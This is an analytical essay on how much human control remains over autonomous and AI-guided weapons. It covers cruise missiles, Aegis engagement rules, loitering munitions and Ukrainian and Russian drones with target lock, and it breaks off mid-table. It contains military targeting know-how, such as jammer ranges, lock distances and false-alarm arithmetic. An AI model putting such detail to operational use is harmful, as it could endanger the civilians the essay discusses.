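Horowitz compares his imagined air-to-air missile, guided by computer vision, with the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service. A commander and a pilot make the same decisions in both cases, and in his view the difference is that the new missile has a smarter seeker. He argues that the uncrewed aircraft sent against bombers would have passed demanding tests of its ability to identify the right aircraft, and that the commander who sent it would be accountable for the result.

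The claim about existing practice is sound, and Horowitz acknowledges the risk to civilians. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a 2026 interview with Schneider, he describes a missile that homes in on radar. A pilot believes there is an enemy radar ahead and fires. The missile flies some distance, switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. He says the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. He calls this "the status quo of autonomy in weapons systems", and points out that precision weapons replaced the area bombing of the Second World War, which killed far more indiscriminately.

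The cruise missile precedent is a good reply to anyone who thinks that unsupervised weapons are new. It is a weaker defence of the next generation of weapons, since a critic can accept the precedent and conclude that the older missile was already objectionable. The comparison with area bombing doesn't settle this either, because it shows that landing close to the aim point saves lives, not that software should be allowed to choose the aim point.

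The analogy is flawed because the same people can give the same authority while knowing much less about what the weapon will hit. Horowitz himself explains human judgement as an "informed human decision before the use of force". An officer who approves a Tomahawk strike on a command post can look at a photograph of the building. The pilot in the radar example at least has a belief about a particular radar. The commander who sends an aircraft to hunt bombers knows the kind of target and the area, but the aircraft selects the particular bombers, possibly hours later. All of them are responsible for the attack, but their decisions about the target are not equally informed.

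Horowitz writes that an autonomous tank would probably need a large degree of human oversight and a narrower mission, because it could meet so many different circumstances and targets. He adds that autonomous weapons are easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. A commander can authorise a tank's mission just as fully as a missile's, so if authorisation were enough, the tank wouldn't need the extra oversight. The deciding factor seems to be whether the person launching the weapon can predict what it will attack. The argument for relying on approval before launch is therefore much stronger for bombers over open sea than for vehicles in a town.

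### When the target can move

Suppose a crew sees an enemy warship 1,000 kilometres away and launches a missile at once. The missile takes about 70 minutes to get there. At 30 knots the ship can travel 64 kilometres in that time, in any direction, so it may be anywhere in a circle of roughly 13,000 square kilometres. If the sighting was already an hour old at launch, the circle grows to about 45,000 square kilometres. The missile therefore has to search for the ship, starting from the reported coordinates, and the crew has to give it a description of the target.

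The US Navy tried approving targets before launch with an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, which entered service on surface ships in 1982. The missile flew by inertial navigation and then used a radar seeker to find a ship. Before the Navy had bought any in quantity, GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981) warned that the fleet's ability to detect, classify and target ships beyond the horizon was "seriously limited". Tests and exercises in 1978 had shown that the fleet was especially weak at identifying ships. GAO recommended another assessment under more realistic conditions.

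*Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a post on the history blog Naval Gazing that draws mainly on Norman Friedman's book *Network-Centric Warfare*, describes how the US Navy tried to keep track of target ships. The Navy pooled reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and direction-finders, estimated where each ship had gone since the last report, and usually got the result to the launching crew in under an hour. Planners then chose a flight path on which the missile was more likely to detect the target than to detect a passing merchant ship. The search used up so much of the missile's 450-nautical-mile range that its effective range was about 250 nautical miles (460 kilometres). If the sighting was an hour old at launch, a 30-knot ship at that distance could be anywhere in an area of about 23,000 square kilometres by the time the missile arrived.

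A missile that attacked the first ship it detected might easily hit the wrong one. The designers therefore added a receiver to pick up radar signals typical of the intended target, which worked only if the target had its radar on. In one simulation in the 1980s, 139 missiles produced 17 hits on the intended ship, 53 on other enemy ships and eight on neutral ships. The Navy had wanted 90 percent to hit the original target. Naval Gazing describes it as a respectable result that half the missiles hit some enemy ship. That may be true for sinking a fleet, but the result looks much worse for human control, because the missiles hit one neutral ship for roughly every two intended targets. The blog doesn't describe the simulated traffic or tactics, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

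According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, the missile was short-lived because ships were hard to identify and target at such distances, and because a fast ship could move far during the missile's flight. The end of the Cold War also removed much of its purpose, and the Navy converted the missiles to attack land targets.

Sending a missile updates in flight can keep it aimed at the moving ship a person chose, but this again requires a communication link. C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015) quotes the manufacturer, Raytheon, on a test in which a surveillance aircraft watched a moving ship and a command centre in California passed updates to a Tomahawk in flight. The missile hit the ship. These updates need very little bandwidth, since a position fits in a short message. If one arrives every ten minutes, a 30-knot ship can move at most about nine kilometres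 between them, which leaves some 270 square kilometres to search instead of 13,000. The difficult part is keeping an aircraft close enough to watch an enemy warship for over an hour.

The Navy is again adding a ship-finding seeker to the Tomahawk. The Department of Defense's *Modernized Selected Acquisition Report (MSAR)* shows that by the end of 2023, the expected date for first operational use had slipped from December 2024 to September 2027, after repeated redesigns of the seeker and trouble integrating its active and passive sensors. DOT&E's *Tomahawk Weapon System (TWS)* reports no operational tests of the new version in fiscal year 2024. Modern sensors may well identify ships better than those of the 1980s, but there is no public test result to compare with the old simulation.

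### Image recognition at the end of a planned route

Ukraine's long-range drones follow a route planned in advance, then search for a target at the end. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* gives the defence ministry's account of "middle strike" drones, which attack up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Before launch, planning software helps choose a route around air defences and jammers. An operator flies the drone until it reaches a designated square of the map, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting.

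The drone works out its position without satellite signals by comparing roads, rivers and other features with stored satellite images, much as early Tomahawks used maps and pictures. Unlike those missiles, it also has software that searches the live video for military equipment resembling its training examples, marks what it recognises as a valid target and steers the drone into a dive. The ministry describes no step at which a person confirms the target.

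How much this changes the human decision depends on whether the officer approved a specific target or an area. If the officer approved a particular fuel depot, image recognition mostly helps the drone find the depot and strike it accurately. It could also add a safeguard if the drone aborts when nothing at the location matches. If the officer approved a square of the map because trucks gather there, the software selects the truck. At an assumed 40 metres per second, a drone takes 83 minutes to cover 200 kilometres, long enough for a truck at 54 kilometres an hour to drive 75 kilometres. The trucks seen before launch may have left, and others may have arrived.

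The ministry says that the software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but it gives no error rates. Russian forces have started painting vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse the software. Even perfect recognition of vehicles wouldn't have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated information was about who used the building. The software can correct for a truck that has moved since approval, if the officer was willing to approve any truck of that type in the area.

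## Approving a set of targets in advance

A pre-approved target set is a group of targets that a person authorises before the weapon finds them, either by listing the objects or by describing them. For example, an officer might authorise attacks on any truck of a certain type in an area.

### From a list of bridges to everything in a field

| Target set | Example | What the approver knows | What the machine decides |
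|---|---|---|---|
| Named objects at known places | Two bridges and a fuel depot | Which objects, where they stand, and roughly who is near them | Whether the thing in view is the one on the list |
| One class of object in a bounded area and time | Tanks in one valley between 14:00 and 16:00 | The type of target, and what scouts recently saw in the valley | Which objects are tanks, which of them to attack, and when |
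| One class of object anywhere | Any air-defence radar the weapon can reach | The type of target | Which objects belong to the class, and where and when to attack |
| Anything present in an area | Whatever is in one field tonight | The place, and who was there at the last check | Which of the things present to attack; it may hardly need to recognise them |

A list of named objects works much like the fixed coordinates of a cruise missile. Replacing the list with a description is the big change, because nobody will have looked at the particular objects that the weapon attacks.

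Armed forces have long used such descriptions. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), the first mass-produced American weapon of this kind was the "Fido" torpedo, which aircraft first dropped in combat in May 1943. It homed in on the sound of German U-boats. The aircrew chose the area of water, and the torpedo attacked the submarine it detected there.

Approval to strike targets "anywhere" is limited by the drone's fuel, but can still cover a very large area. A drone with a range of 60 kilometres can reach any point in a circle of about 11,300 square kilometres. A valley two kilometres wide and five long covers ten square kilometres. Scouts can watch the valley for a day and report to the commander on who uses it, but they cannot do this for the whole circle.

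The rows are ordered from narrow to wide, but the danger to civilians does not always increase in that order. If scouts have watched a field all day and seen only soldiers, approving an attack on anything in it may be safer than approving attacks on one type of vehicle across a whole province. The approver then has to be right about who will be in the field, since the weapon will also attack a medic who walks into it later.

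Restricting area and time also limits the damage faulty software can do. Scharre points out in *Army of None* that a missile that searches briefly can hit the wrong thing only if something unsuitable matches its target profile and is in view during the search. A weapon that searches for hours passes many more possible targets. US policy reflects this risk by requiring tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions, according to an annotated copy of Directive 3000.09 from CNAS (2023). Scharre notes there that the earlier text used the stricter word "ensure".

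### Why the surroundings matter as much as the list

Suppose a commander approves attacks on tanks in an area that contains 5 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles. The software recognises 95 percent of the tanks and mistakes 1 percent of the civilian vehicles for tanks, and the weapons attack everything it labels a tank. On average, the weapons make 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 correct attacks and 200 × 0.01 = 2 wrong ones, so about 30 percent of the attacks are wrong. With the same approved targets and software but only 20 civilian vehicles in the area, they make 0.2 wrong attacks on average, or about 4 percent of the total.

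In general,

share of attacks that are wrong = C × f / (C × f + T × d)

where T is the number of tanks, d the detection rate, C the number of civilian vehicles and f the false-alarm rate. Sending the weapons to the quieter area reduces the wrong attacks exactly as much as cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would. A commander can do the former with a map.

The calculation assumes that the software examines each vehicle once, that there are enough warheads for every vehicle it flags, and that its error rates in the field match those in testing. It also assumes that every tank is real and still able to fight. The next table changes some of these assumptions, using invented but not extreme numbers. "Wrong" here includes strikes on decoys and wrecks.

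| Situation, with 200 civilian vehicles | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 working tanks, as above | 4.75 | 2 | 30% |
| The enemy adds 5 decoys that look exactly like tanks | 4.75 | 6.75 | 59% |
| 3 of the 5 tanks are already wrecks | 1.9 | 4.85 | 72% |
| Fog cuts detection to 70% and raises false alarms to 5% | 3.5 | 10 | 74% |
| The tanks have left | 0 | 2 | 100% |

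A strike on a decoy in an empty field harms nobody, but a strike on one beside a house might harm someone. The last row is the most worrying for civilians, because false alarms continue after the real targets have gone. An approval that was reasonable when given can result only in mistaken strikes a few hours later.

A confidence score from the software might not reveal any of this. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a ground robot that is 95 percent confident it sees an enemy truck. That figure reflects how well the image fits what the software has learned. The software can be just as confident and wrong if fog makes it mistake every vehicle for a truck, or if someone has put up cardboard wheels to fool it.

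Checking each vehicle again may not help either. A drone that circles, checks each of the 200 civilian vehicles ten times and attacks at the first match will attack about 19 of them if its errors are independent. Real errors are probably not independent, since a tractor that looks like a tank once is likely to look like one again, so the number should be lower. But Scharre points out that weapons with the same software will also all make the same mistake, whereas two soldiers might disagree.

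The US Army's Patriot air-defence system had this problem in Iraq in 2003. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper, cites an official review that counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the first 30 days, when coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. Patriot batteries also shot down two coalition aircraft. If all nine of the other engagements were against real missiles, 18 percent of the total were against friendly aircraft, even though the mistakes affected only about 0.005 percent of coalition flights.

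### Engagement doctrines on Aegis warships

A captain can write down an advance approval as a set of rules. Aegis, the combat system on US destroyers and cruisers, can follow more than 100 objects on radar at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The crew programs it with "doctrine statements", if-then rules about what to do when a radar contact has certain features. According to Montgomery, these features are the contact's position, course, speed, identity, reply to an electronic query that helps tell friend from foe, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water.

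*Army of None* describes the procedure, mostly from interviews with Captain Galluch, who commanded the destroyer USS Ramage. Months before a deployment, the officers and senior sailors who work on Aegis draft rules for the threats they expect in that region, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew tests the rules against the local traffic with the weapons physically disconnected, to check whether anything there would make the system fire in peacetime. The rules then stay off until the captain activates them, which takes seconds. The captain can authorize the officer on watch to activate them, but only by written order.

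The rules can let Aegis do more on its own against some threats than others. In manual mode, sailors carry out each engagement. The "Semi-Auto" and "Auto SM" settings automate more of the preparation, but a person still has to act before the ship fires a missile. Aegis fires by itself only under "Auto-Special", at whatever meets the conditions. A captain might require a person to act before Aegis fires at aircraft but allow automatic fire at cruise missiles, which leave less time to respond. Galluch would keep Auto-Special for an attack with more missiles than ten or twelve people on watch could handle.

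This is about as well informed as approval of a description can be. The captain knows the region, has seen the rules tested there, and can keep the set narrow. The system also checks the conditions against current radar data on each contact, so an airliner that took off after the crew wrote the rules would not necessarily match them. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Scharre thinks a system following well-written rules would not have fired, because the airliner was on a commercial route and transmitting its identity. That is plausible, provided the rules included those conditions.

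The people who use Aegis are more cautious about it. The operators Montgomery interviewed did not fully understand how the rules interact. They also knew that coastlines and turbulent air can make a radar detect false objects or miss real ones. The Navy therefore normally requires a human step before firing. Montgomery thinks this is also dangerous, because supersonic missiles may leave the crew only seconds to complete that step.

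The more serious problem with applying the Aegis example to a vehicle with a weak link is that an Aegis crew stays aboard and can intervene. When Scharre watched a demonstration of Auto-Special, a sailor kept a hand on the key that disables the weapons and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. The crew then destroyed a second simulated missile in flight to show that they could. In the U.S. Army interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he rejects the idea that an unsupervised weapon merely continues this practice. He says it would be like switching the ship to Auto-Special, turning it towards the enemy and having everybody leave. When he asked Galluch about such a ship, it was the only question in four hours that the captain could not answer immediately.

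### Carey's expiring map cells

Carey cites Aegis as a precedent in his Lieber Institute essay, but he thinks that selecting rules is not enough for drones. A single flight might cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground, and the same rules would not suit all three. Changing them in flight would require the link that the drone has lost. He proposes attaching the rules to places and times instead:

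1. Testers certify how far each type of drone can be trusted to run a given "programme", meaning the classes of target it may attack, its rules for attacking them and its level of autonomy.
2. A commander divides the operating area into cells and classifies the risk in each.
3. For each cell, the commander sets the highest level of autonomy allowed and the hours during which the permission lasts.
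4. The crew loads this map before launch. The drone then changes programme by itself when it crosses a line or its clock reaches a set time.
5. When the permission runs out, the drone drops to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new one.

In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a suitably certified drone could attack a defined class of target without asking for approval. If the cell contained a hospital, only drones with a higher rating could choose targets, and the others would need direct human control. Carey compares this with declared minefields and with kill boxes, which are areas that commanders open to attack for a limited period. Each decision would have an author, a time and an expiry, so after a bad strike investigators could ask whether the commander had classified the cell correctly and whether the drone deserved its rating.

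This fits with the false-alarm calculation, because it lets commanders use the software where there are few civilians it could mistake for targets. It also sets a sensible default for a lost link, because the drone's clock can end its permission without a signal.

Determining the drone's own position may be harder. Carey acknowledges that a drone's estimate of its position drifts when it has no outside reference. He says testers can measure the drift and refuse certification if it is too large. A drone that might be 300 metres from its calculated position has to keep that position at least 300 metres inside the edge of a cell to be sure of being in the cell. In a square cell one kilometre across, that leaves only 16 percent of the area.

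The main objection is that civilians move after the commander has drawn the map. A car at 54 kilometres per hour crosses a one-kilometre cell in 67 seconds, so a cell that was empty at noon can have a family in it at 12:02, with most of a two-hour permission still to run. Expiry limits how old the information can get, but it gives the drone no information about new arrivals. Even if an observer sees the car and the commander withdraws the permission, a drone without a link will not receive the order. Carey rejects rules alone because a commander cannot change them when it matters, but the same objection applies to the map.

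Carey accepts that getting the cells right and keeping them right "is the real work", that certification guarantees nothing, and that commanders will still have to trade military gain against civilian risk. He expects staffs to manage because they already produce this kind of intelligence, but the workload could be enormous. The zone he describes reaches about 25 kilometres beyond the front, so ten kilometres of front would need 250 one-kilometre cells. Renewing each cell every two hours would take 3,000 decisions a day, or 50 hours of work at a minute per decision.

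Larger cells or longer permissions would reduce the work but make the information cruder. Carey would also welcome maps drafted by AI, as long as people still make the decision. But he objects to drone operators approving a machine's targets in seconds, and a commander who had to sign off on 3,000 machine-drafted cells would be in much the same position.

An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, suggests setting the machine's freedom according to the stakes of each action. The machine might reposition itself freely but need a person's approval for a strike near protected civilian buildings. It would also refer decisions to a person whenever its confidence in its own information dropped. Unlike a map, this approach could in principle respond to the family in the car, but the machine would have to detect them first. Without a link, it could not consult anyone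 and could only hold or abort.

### Advance control directives

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, borrows the idea of an advance care directive from medicine. Patients use one to record which treatments they want or refuse, in case they later become unable to decide. An advance control directive would do something similar for a machine that will be out of contact, or that acts too fast or too slowly for a person to follow.

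Staff first build a simulation from what they know about their own forces, the enemy, the terrain and the likely weather. A team that includes the commander, lawyers and technical experts then runs the machine through different scenarios at a speed people can follow, which might mean slowing down a defence against incoming missiles or speeding up a long undersea patrol. The team decides what the machine may do, what conditions trigger each action and what it must never do, and sets this out in a directive. Staff check that the machine has received the directive and interprets it correctly, and the commander signs it. In the field, the machine compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and acts within its limits. When contact returns, it sends back its records, which the team uses to prepare the next directive.

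The document would describe the machine, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also state who is responsible for what, and cover safety, recovery of damaged vehicles and record-keeping. It could include a map like Carey's. The document's main advantage is that a commander can spend days on questions that an operator would have to answer in seconds. Devitt insists that the commander must also have the relevant facts because, by analogy with informed consent, a commander who received only part of the information has not really made the decision.

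Devitt acknowledges the model's weaknesses. Medical directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but a good deal of evidence suggests that they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. The patient's condition changes quickly, and the situation that arises is one nobody discussed. Devitt says that military planners should take this seriously, but replies that a machine cannot change its mind about the agreement and that planners can restrict it to a few functions. The restriction helps, but the inability to change its mind seems less reassuring, because the machine may carry on with a plan that no longer makes sense. Devitt doesn't say which weapons could justifiably have such a directive, only that any that are justified ought to have one.

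Civilians who arrive after approval are a problem here too. A directive can forbid an attack when civilians are near the target, but the rule works only if the machine can recognise them. A drone without a link has nobody to notice that the situation differs from what the directive assumed, as a doctor and a relative can when they read a patient's directive at the bedside.

The two cases also differ morally, because a patient accepts risks to their own body while a commander approves risks to other people. Devitt responds to a related worry by pointing out that commanders still face legal responsibility and lasting distress if things go wrong. That gives commanders a reason to be careful, but it doesn't mean the people living under the drone's route have consented.

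### Harpy, the V2U and a field near Chasiv Yar

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that circles over a large area and attacks air-defence radars that are transmitting. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists weapons of this kind, along with Aegis and Patriot, among the autonomous systems that states have fielded for decades. Saxon's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016) states that the last decision a human makes is to launch Harpy. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, told Saxon in 2015 that there was "always a man-in-the-loop" during target acquisition and that current systems had no loitering mode. Its promotional material, however, said that Harpy loiters for many hours and detects, attacks and destroys radars autonomously. Both accounts could be true if the promotional material described an older version,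 but a buyer relying on that material would not expect to approve each target.

On the scale above, Harpy's target set is one class of object over a wide area. False alarms are probably less of a problem than they are for tanks, because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. But Harpy cannot detect from the signal what is next to the radar. Horowitz's imagined radar on a hospital would be a correct match, and a mobile radar could drive into a village while Harpy circled.

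Russia's V2U drone searches for targets with a camera. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* reports that the drone compares its camera images with stored images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences, and can attack without any link to an operator. It flies for up to an hour at 60 kilometres per hour. The account is based on crashed drones and partly on information from one Canadian analyst who uses the name Roy. The article gives no error rates, and wreckage can show what equipment a drone carries but not how often it picks the right target.

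The surroundings could matter a great deal for such a drone. If its camera covers a strip 200 metres wide, it searches 12 square kilometres in an hour. With 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, it would pass 240 of them. If it met no real targets and had the 1 percent false-alarm rate used earlier, it would have about a 91 percent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle within the hour. The V2U's actual false-alarm rate may be much lower than 1 percent, or it may be higher.

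In July 2026, a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region, according to a New York Times report cited in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But if they had picked that particular petrol station, their choice was close to the narrow end of the scale, and the deaths came from a flying error. A false-alarm rate would not include these deaths, because the drone had not mistaken anything for a propane tank.

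The widest target set in any of these accounts comes from Ukraine. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a June 2026 report claiming that Ukrainian forces tested ten drones near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without a human taking part in the final decision. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement.

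Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drones struck a field and killed at least two combatants, and quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Taken literally, the quote means people approved a place and the drones attacked whatever they found there. If the software was looking specifically for soldiers, the target set was narrower, covering one class of target in a small area. Neither account explains how anyone checked the field for civilians beforehand, or what the drones would have done about a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender. If the drones did cut their links, there may be no video showing who was there.

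## Approval just before the link is lost

With a target lock, a human chooses the target much closer to the time of the strike. The operator flies the drone until an object appears on the screen, then marks it, and the drone tracks and hits that object without further commands. If jamming or a hill cuts the video a moment later, the attack continues. Ukrainian crews often do this with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft steered using live video from an onboard camera.

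### Who decides what

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration outside Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose AI-guided drone is used by dozens of military units. A pilot flew an unarmed drone towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone flew the rest of the way to the car on its own. The company says humans select the target and its software takes over for the last 500 metres.

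| Stage | What the person decides | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Where to fly, and whether anything in view is worth attacking | Sends video |
| Lock | That this object is the target | Outlines the object and starts tracking it |
| Approach with a working link | Whether to correct the path or call off the attack | Follows the object and steers |
| Approach without a link | Nothing | Follows the object and steers |

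CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank report based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, describes a widely used system that lets the pilot make small corrections after the lock if the link still works. In a test that WhoWhatWhy watched, the operator took back control just before impact and aborted. Without a link, the pilot can neither correct nor abort, so a vehicle that loses its link after the lock continues the attack by default.

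VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a strike near Borysivka, a Russian-held village on the border. A reconnaissance drone had detected signs that a Russian drone crew was moving into abandoned warehouses. After jamming defeated two ordinary drones, a pilot and a navigator sent a Bumblebee, a drone that can lock onto a target. The navigator compared the video with a digital map and confirmed the building, and the pilot locked on. The drone lost its link near the ground and hit an outside wall. Another drone filmed the explosion, but it was unclear whether anyone was hurt. Two people had checked that this was the right building, but they had only the earlier reconnaissance as evidence of who might be inside.

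### Seconds between lock and impact

According to CSIS, the distance at which onboard software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. These figures come from the military and manufacturers. The time to impact depends on the drone's speed, taken in the table as 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour).

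| Distance at lock | Time to impact | How far a person walks meanwhile | How far a car at 54 km/h drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 12 seconds | 17 metres | 180 metres |
| 500 metres | 20 seconds | 28 metres | 300 metres |
| 1 kilometre | 40 seconds | 56 metres | 600 metres |
| 2 kilometres | 80 seconds | 112 metres | 1.2 kilometres |

These times apply to a stationary target. If the car is driving away at 54 kilometres per hour, the drone gains only ten metres on it each second, so it hits the car 50 seconds after a lock at 500 metres.

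Even so, the operator has much more recent information than they would with a cruise missile that flies for over an hour, or with a drone searching a valley that scouts watched the day before. This is the main advantage of target lock, and it shrinks as developers extend the range.

### Hit rates and how common the systems are

CSIS reports that autonomous guidance raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. It describes this as making strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, which is true only if the starting rate is 20 percent. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. For the best pilots, the software would therefore less than double the rate.

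Other figures depend just as much on interested parties. Nover, writing for GZERO Media, cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who told Reuters in 2024 that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50 percent and predicted 80 percent for the new drones. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025) reports that developers claimed 80 percent while front-line commanders described mixed results. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting works best against fixed, valuable targets. A large improvement under jamming is plausible, but none of these sources provides a controlled comparison with the same crews, targets and weather.

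A hit rate also counts drones that reach what the operator marked when the operator marked the wrong thing. If 100 operators each mistake a farmer's truck for a military one and send a single drone, the drones destroy 15 trucks at a 15 percent hit rate and 75 at a 75 percent rate. Crews who keep sending drones until one hits might destroy the truck anyway. But CSIS says the new systems often need one or two drones per target where crews used to need eight or nine, so the crew gets fewer looks at the truck before destroying it.

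CSIS adds that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. They can learn how to mark a truck as a target in that time, but it is hardly enough training to judge which trucks they should not attack.

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million it built that year. The number has presumably grown a lot since. In *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, says the country will produce over seven million FPV drones this year, but he does not say how many will have target lock. The Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, according to its maker's documents. VTC News reports that drones under full human control were still far more numerous and caused most of the casualties.

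### Three things people call locking

Suppose an operator sees a military truck at a crossroads and "locks on". The truck drives away, and a similar one parks in its place. The drone's next action depends on what the operator chose as the target.

If the operator chose the object, the drone follows the first truck. The Fourth Law's demonstration worked this way, and it is the only one of the three that fits the ICRC's description of locking on to a pre-defined target.

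If the operator chose a spot and left the software to find a vehicle near it, the drone may hit a different vehicle from the one the operator intended. This matters little when only one vehicle is around, but at a busy crossroads the software chooses the target. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex, who described placing a marker "2-3 kilometres away from the car" and letting the drone correct its course. The phrase is ambiguous. He may have marked the car itself while the drone was still that far away, which would be an ordinary long-range lock. If he instead marked a point on the ground two or three kilometres from the car, the car could have been anywhere in a circle of 13 to 28 square kilometres, and he left most of the choice to the drone. Mex also credited the guidance with a 20-kilometre strike on what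 Reuters said "appeared to be a Russian tank".

If the operator chose an area, the drone may attack either truck, or another one several streets away. An analyst cited in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets as they find them. Calling this a lock is misleading, because the operator approves a set of targets in advance, with all the problems of false alarms and new arrivals that Russia's V2U has. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term, partly because an error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

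The operator can also contribute less to the decision while still pressing the same button. Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda, *Znaishov – urazyv* ("Found it, hit it"), quotes someone praising AI that sees a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it when "you" may not even see it. An operator who accepts that square has formally chosen an object, but relies on the AI's identification of it as a target. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it plans to move from target lock to a drone for which the pilot only sets a point on the map. An outside observer would see little difference between one version and the next.

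### What can go wrong after the lock

Suppose a drone locks on to a parked military truck from 500 metres away, and a cyclist then turns into the road and enters the blast area. With a working link, the operator may have time to abort. But CSIS describes portable jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200–300 metres, and the drone has to enter that range to hit the truck. If the link fails at 250 metres, no one can control the drone for the last ten seconds of its 20-second approach.

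The operator has even less time to intervene, because CSIS also reports signal delays of two to three seconds. If the delay totals three seconds and the operator takes two seconds to react, the operator can save the cyclist only if the cyclist appears within the first five seconds after the lock. The tracker might detect a cyclist who appears later, but it is designed to follow the truck.

**The tracker jumps to a similar object.** The truck that a person marked passes behind some trees, and the tracker picks up a different truck coming out the other side. With a working link, the operator might notice the outline jump. Without one, the crew may never learn of the mistake and could easily record the destruction of the wrong truck as a hit.

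The harm from a jump to another vehicle depends on the traffic. In a military convoy, the drone would probably destroy a different military truck from the one the operator approved. On a road that soldiers share with villagers, it could hit a bus of about the same size. The operator can reduce this risk by waiting until the target is alone, if the link lasts that long.

**The object turns out to be civilian at close range.** This may be the hardest of the three to prevent, because the picture improves as the drone approaches. Assume a camera 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view. At 500 metres, a truck 2.5 metres wide covers fewer than two pixels. An operator needs about 16 for an even chance of identifying it, according to the Johnson figures used earlier. This camera provides that many at 50 metres, two seconds before impact. With four times the magnification, it would do so at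 200 metres, eight seconds before impact. With either lens, the camera has its best view of the truck when a local jammer may already have cut the operator off.

Crews can partly get around this by first using a reconnaissance drone with a better camera to identify the target. The lock then depends on someone else's judgement and on the FPV pilot finding the same target.

Software could in theory check the target again at close range and break off the attack. CSIS describes a Ukrainian product trained to recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and infantry, although it could use that ability as easily to attack civilian cars as to avoid them. Recognising people's status is harder. A developer of remotely controlled machine guns told the BBC that AI may fail to distinguish Ukrainian soldiers from Russians in the same uniform (BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*).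 His company's guns detect and track people but have no option to fire automatically.

All these risks are smaller when the target is in the air, where there are few civilians or civilian objects that could be mistaken for it, though falling wreckage can still cause harm on the ground. Ukraine's defence ministry says that operators of its newer interceptor drones select an incoming attack drone and order the engagement, and the interceptor then guides itself (Outlook India, 2026).

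### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone strike mentioned earlier killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. The drone hit a wall on its way to a petrol station. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student who was running away, and two men aged 41 and 48. Early reports gave two dead and nine injured.

The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) investigation for The New York Times, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once it was close, its software chose the object to hit, "most likely propane tanks". No operator had a video link, so nobody locked on to a target.

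The evidence comes from the wreckage of this drone and others that struck the city. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists it item by item, which makes it easier to separate the findings from the conclusions:

| Reported finding | Conclusion drawn from it |
|---|---|
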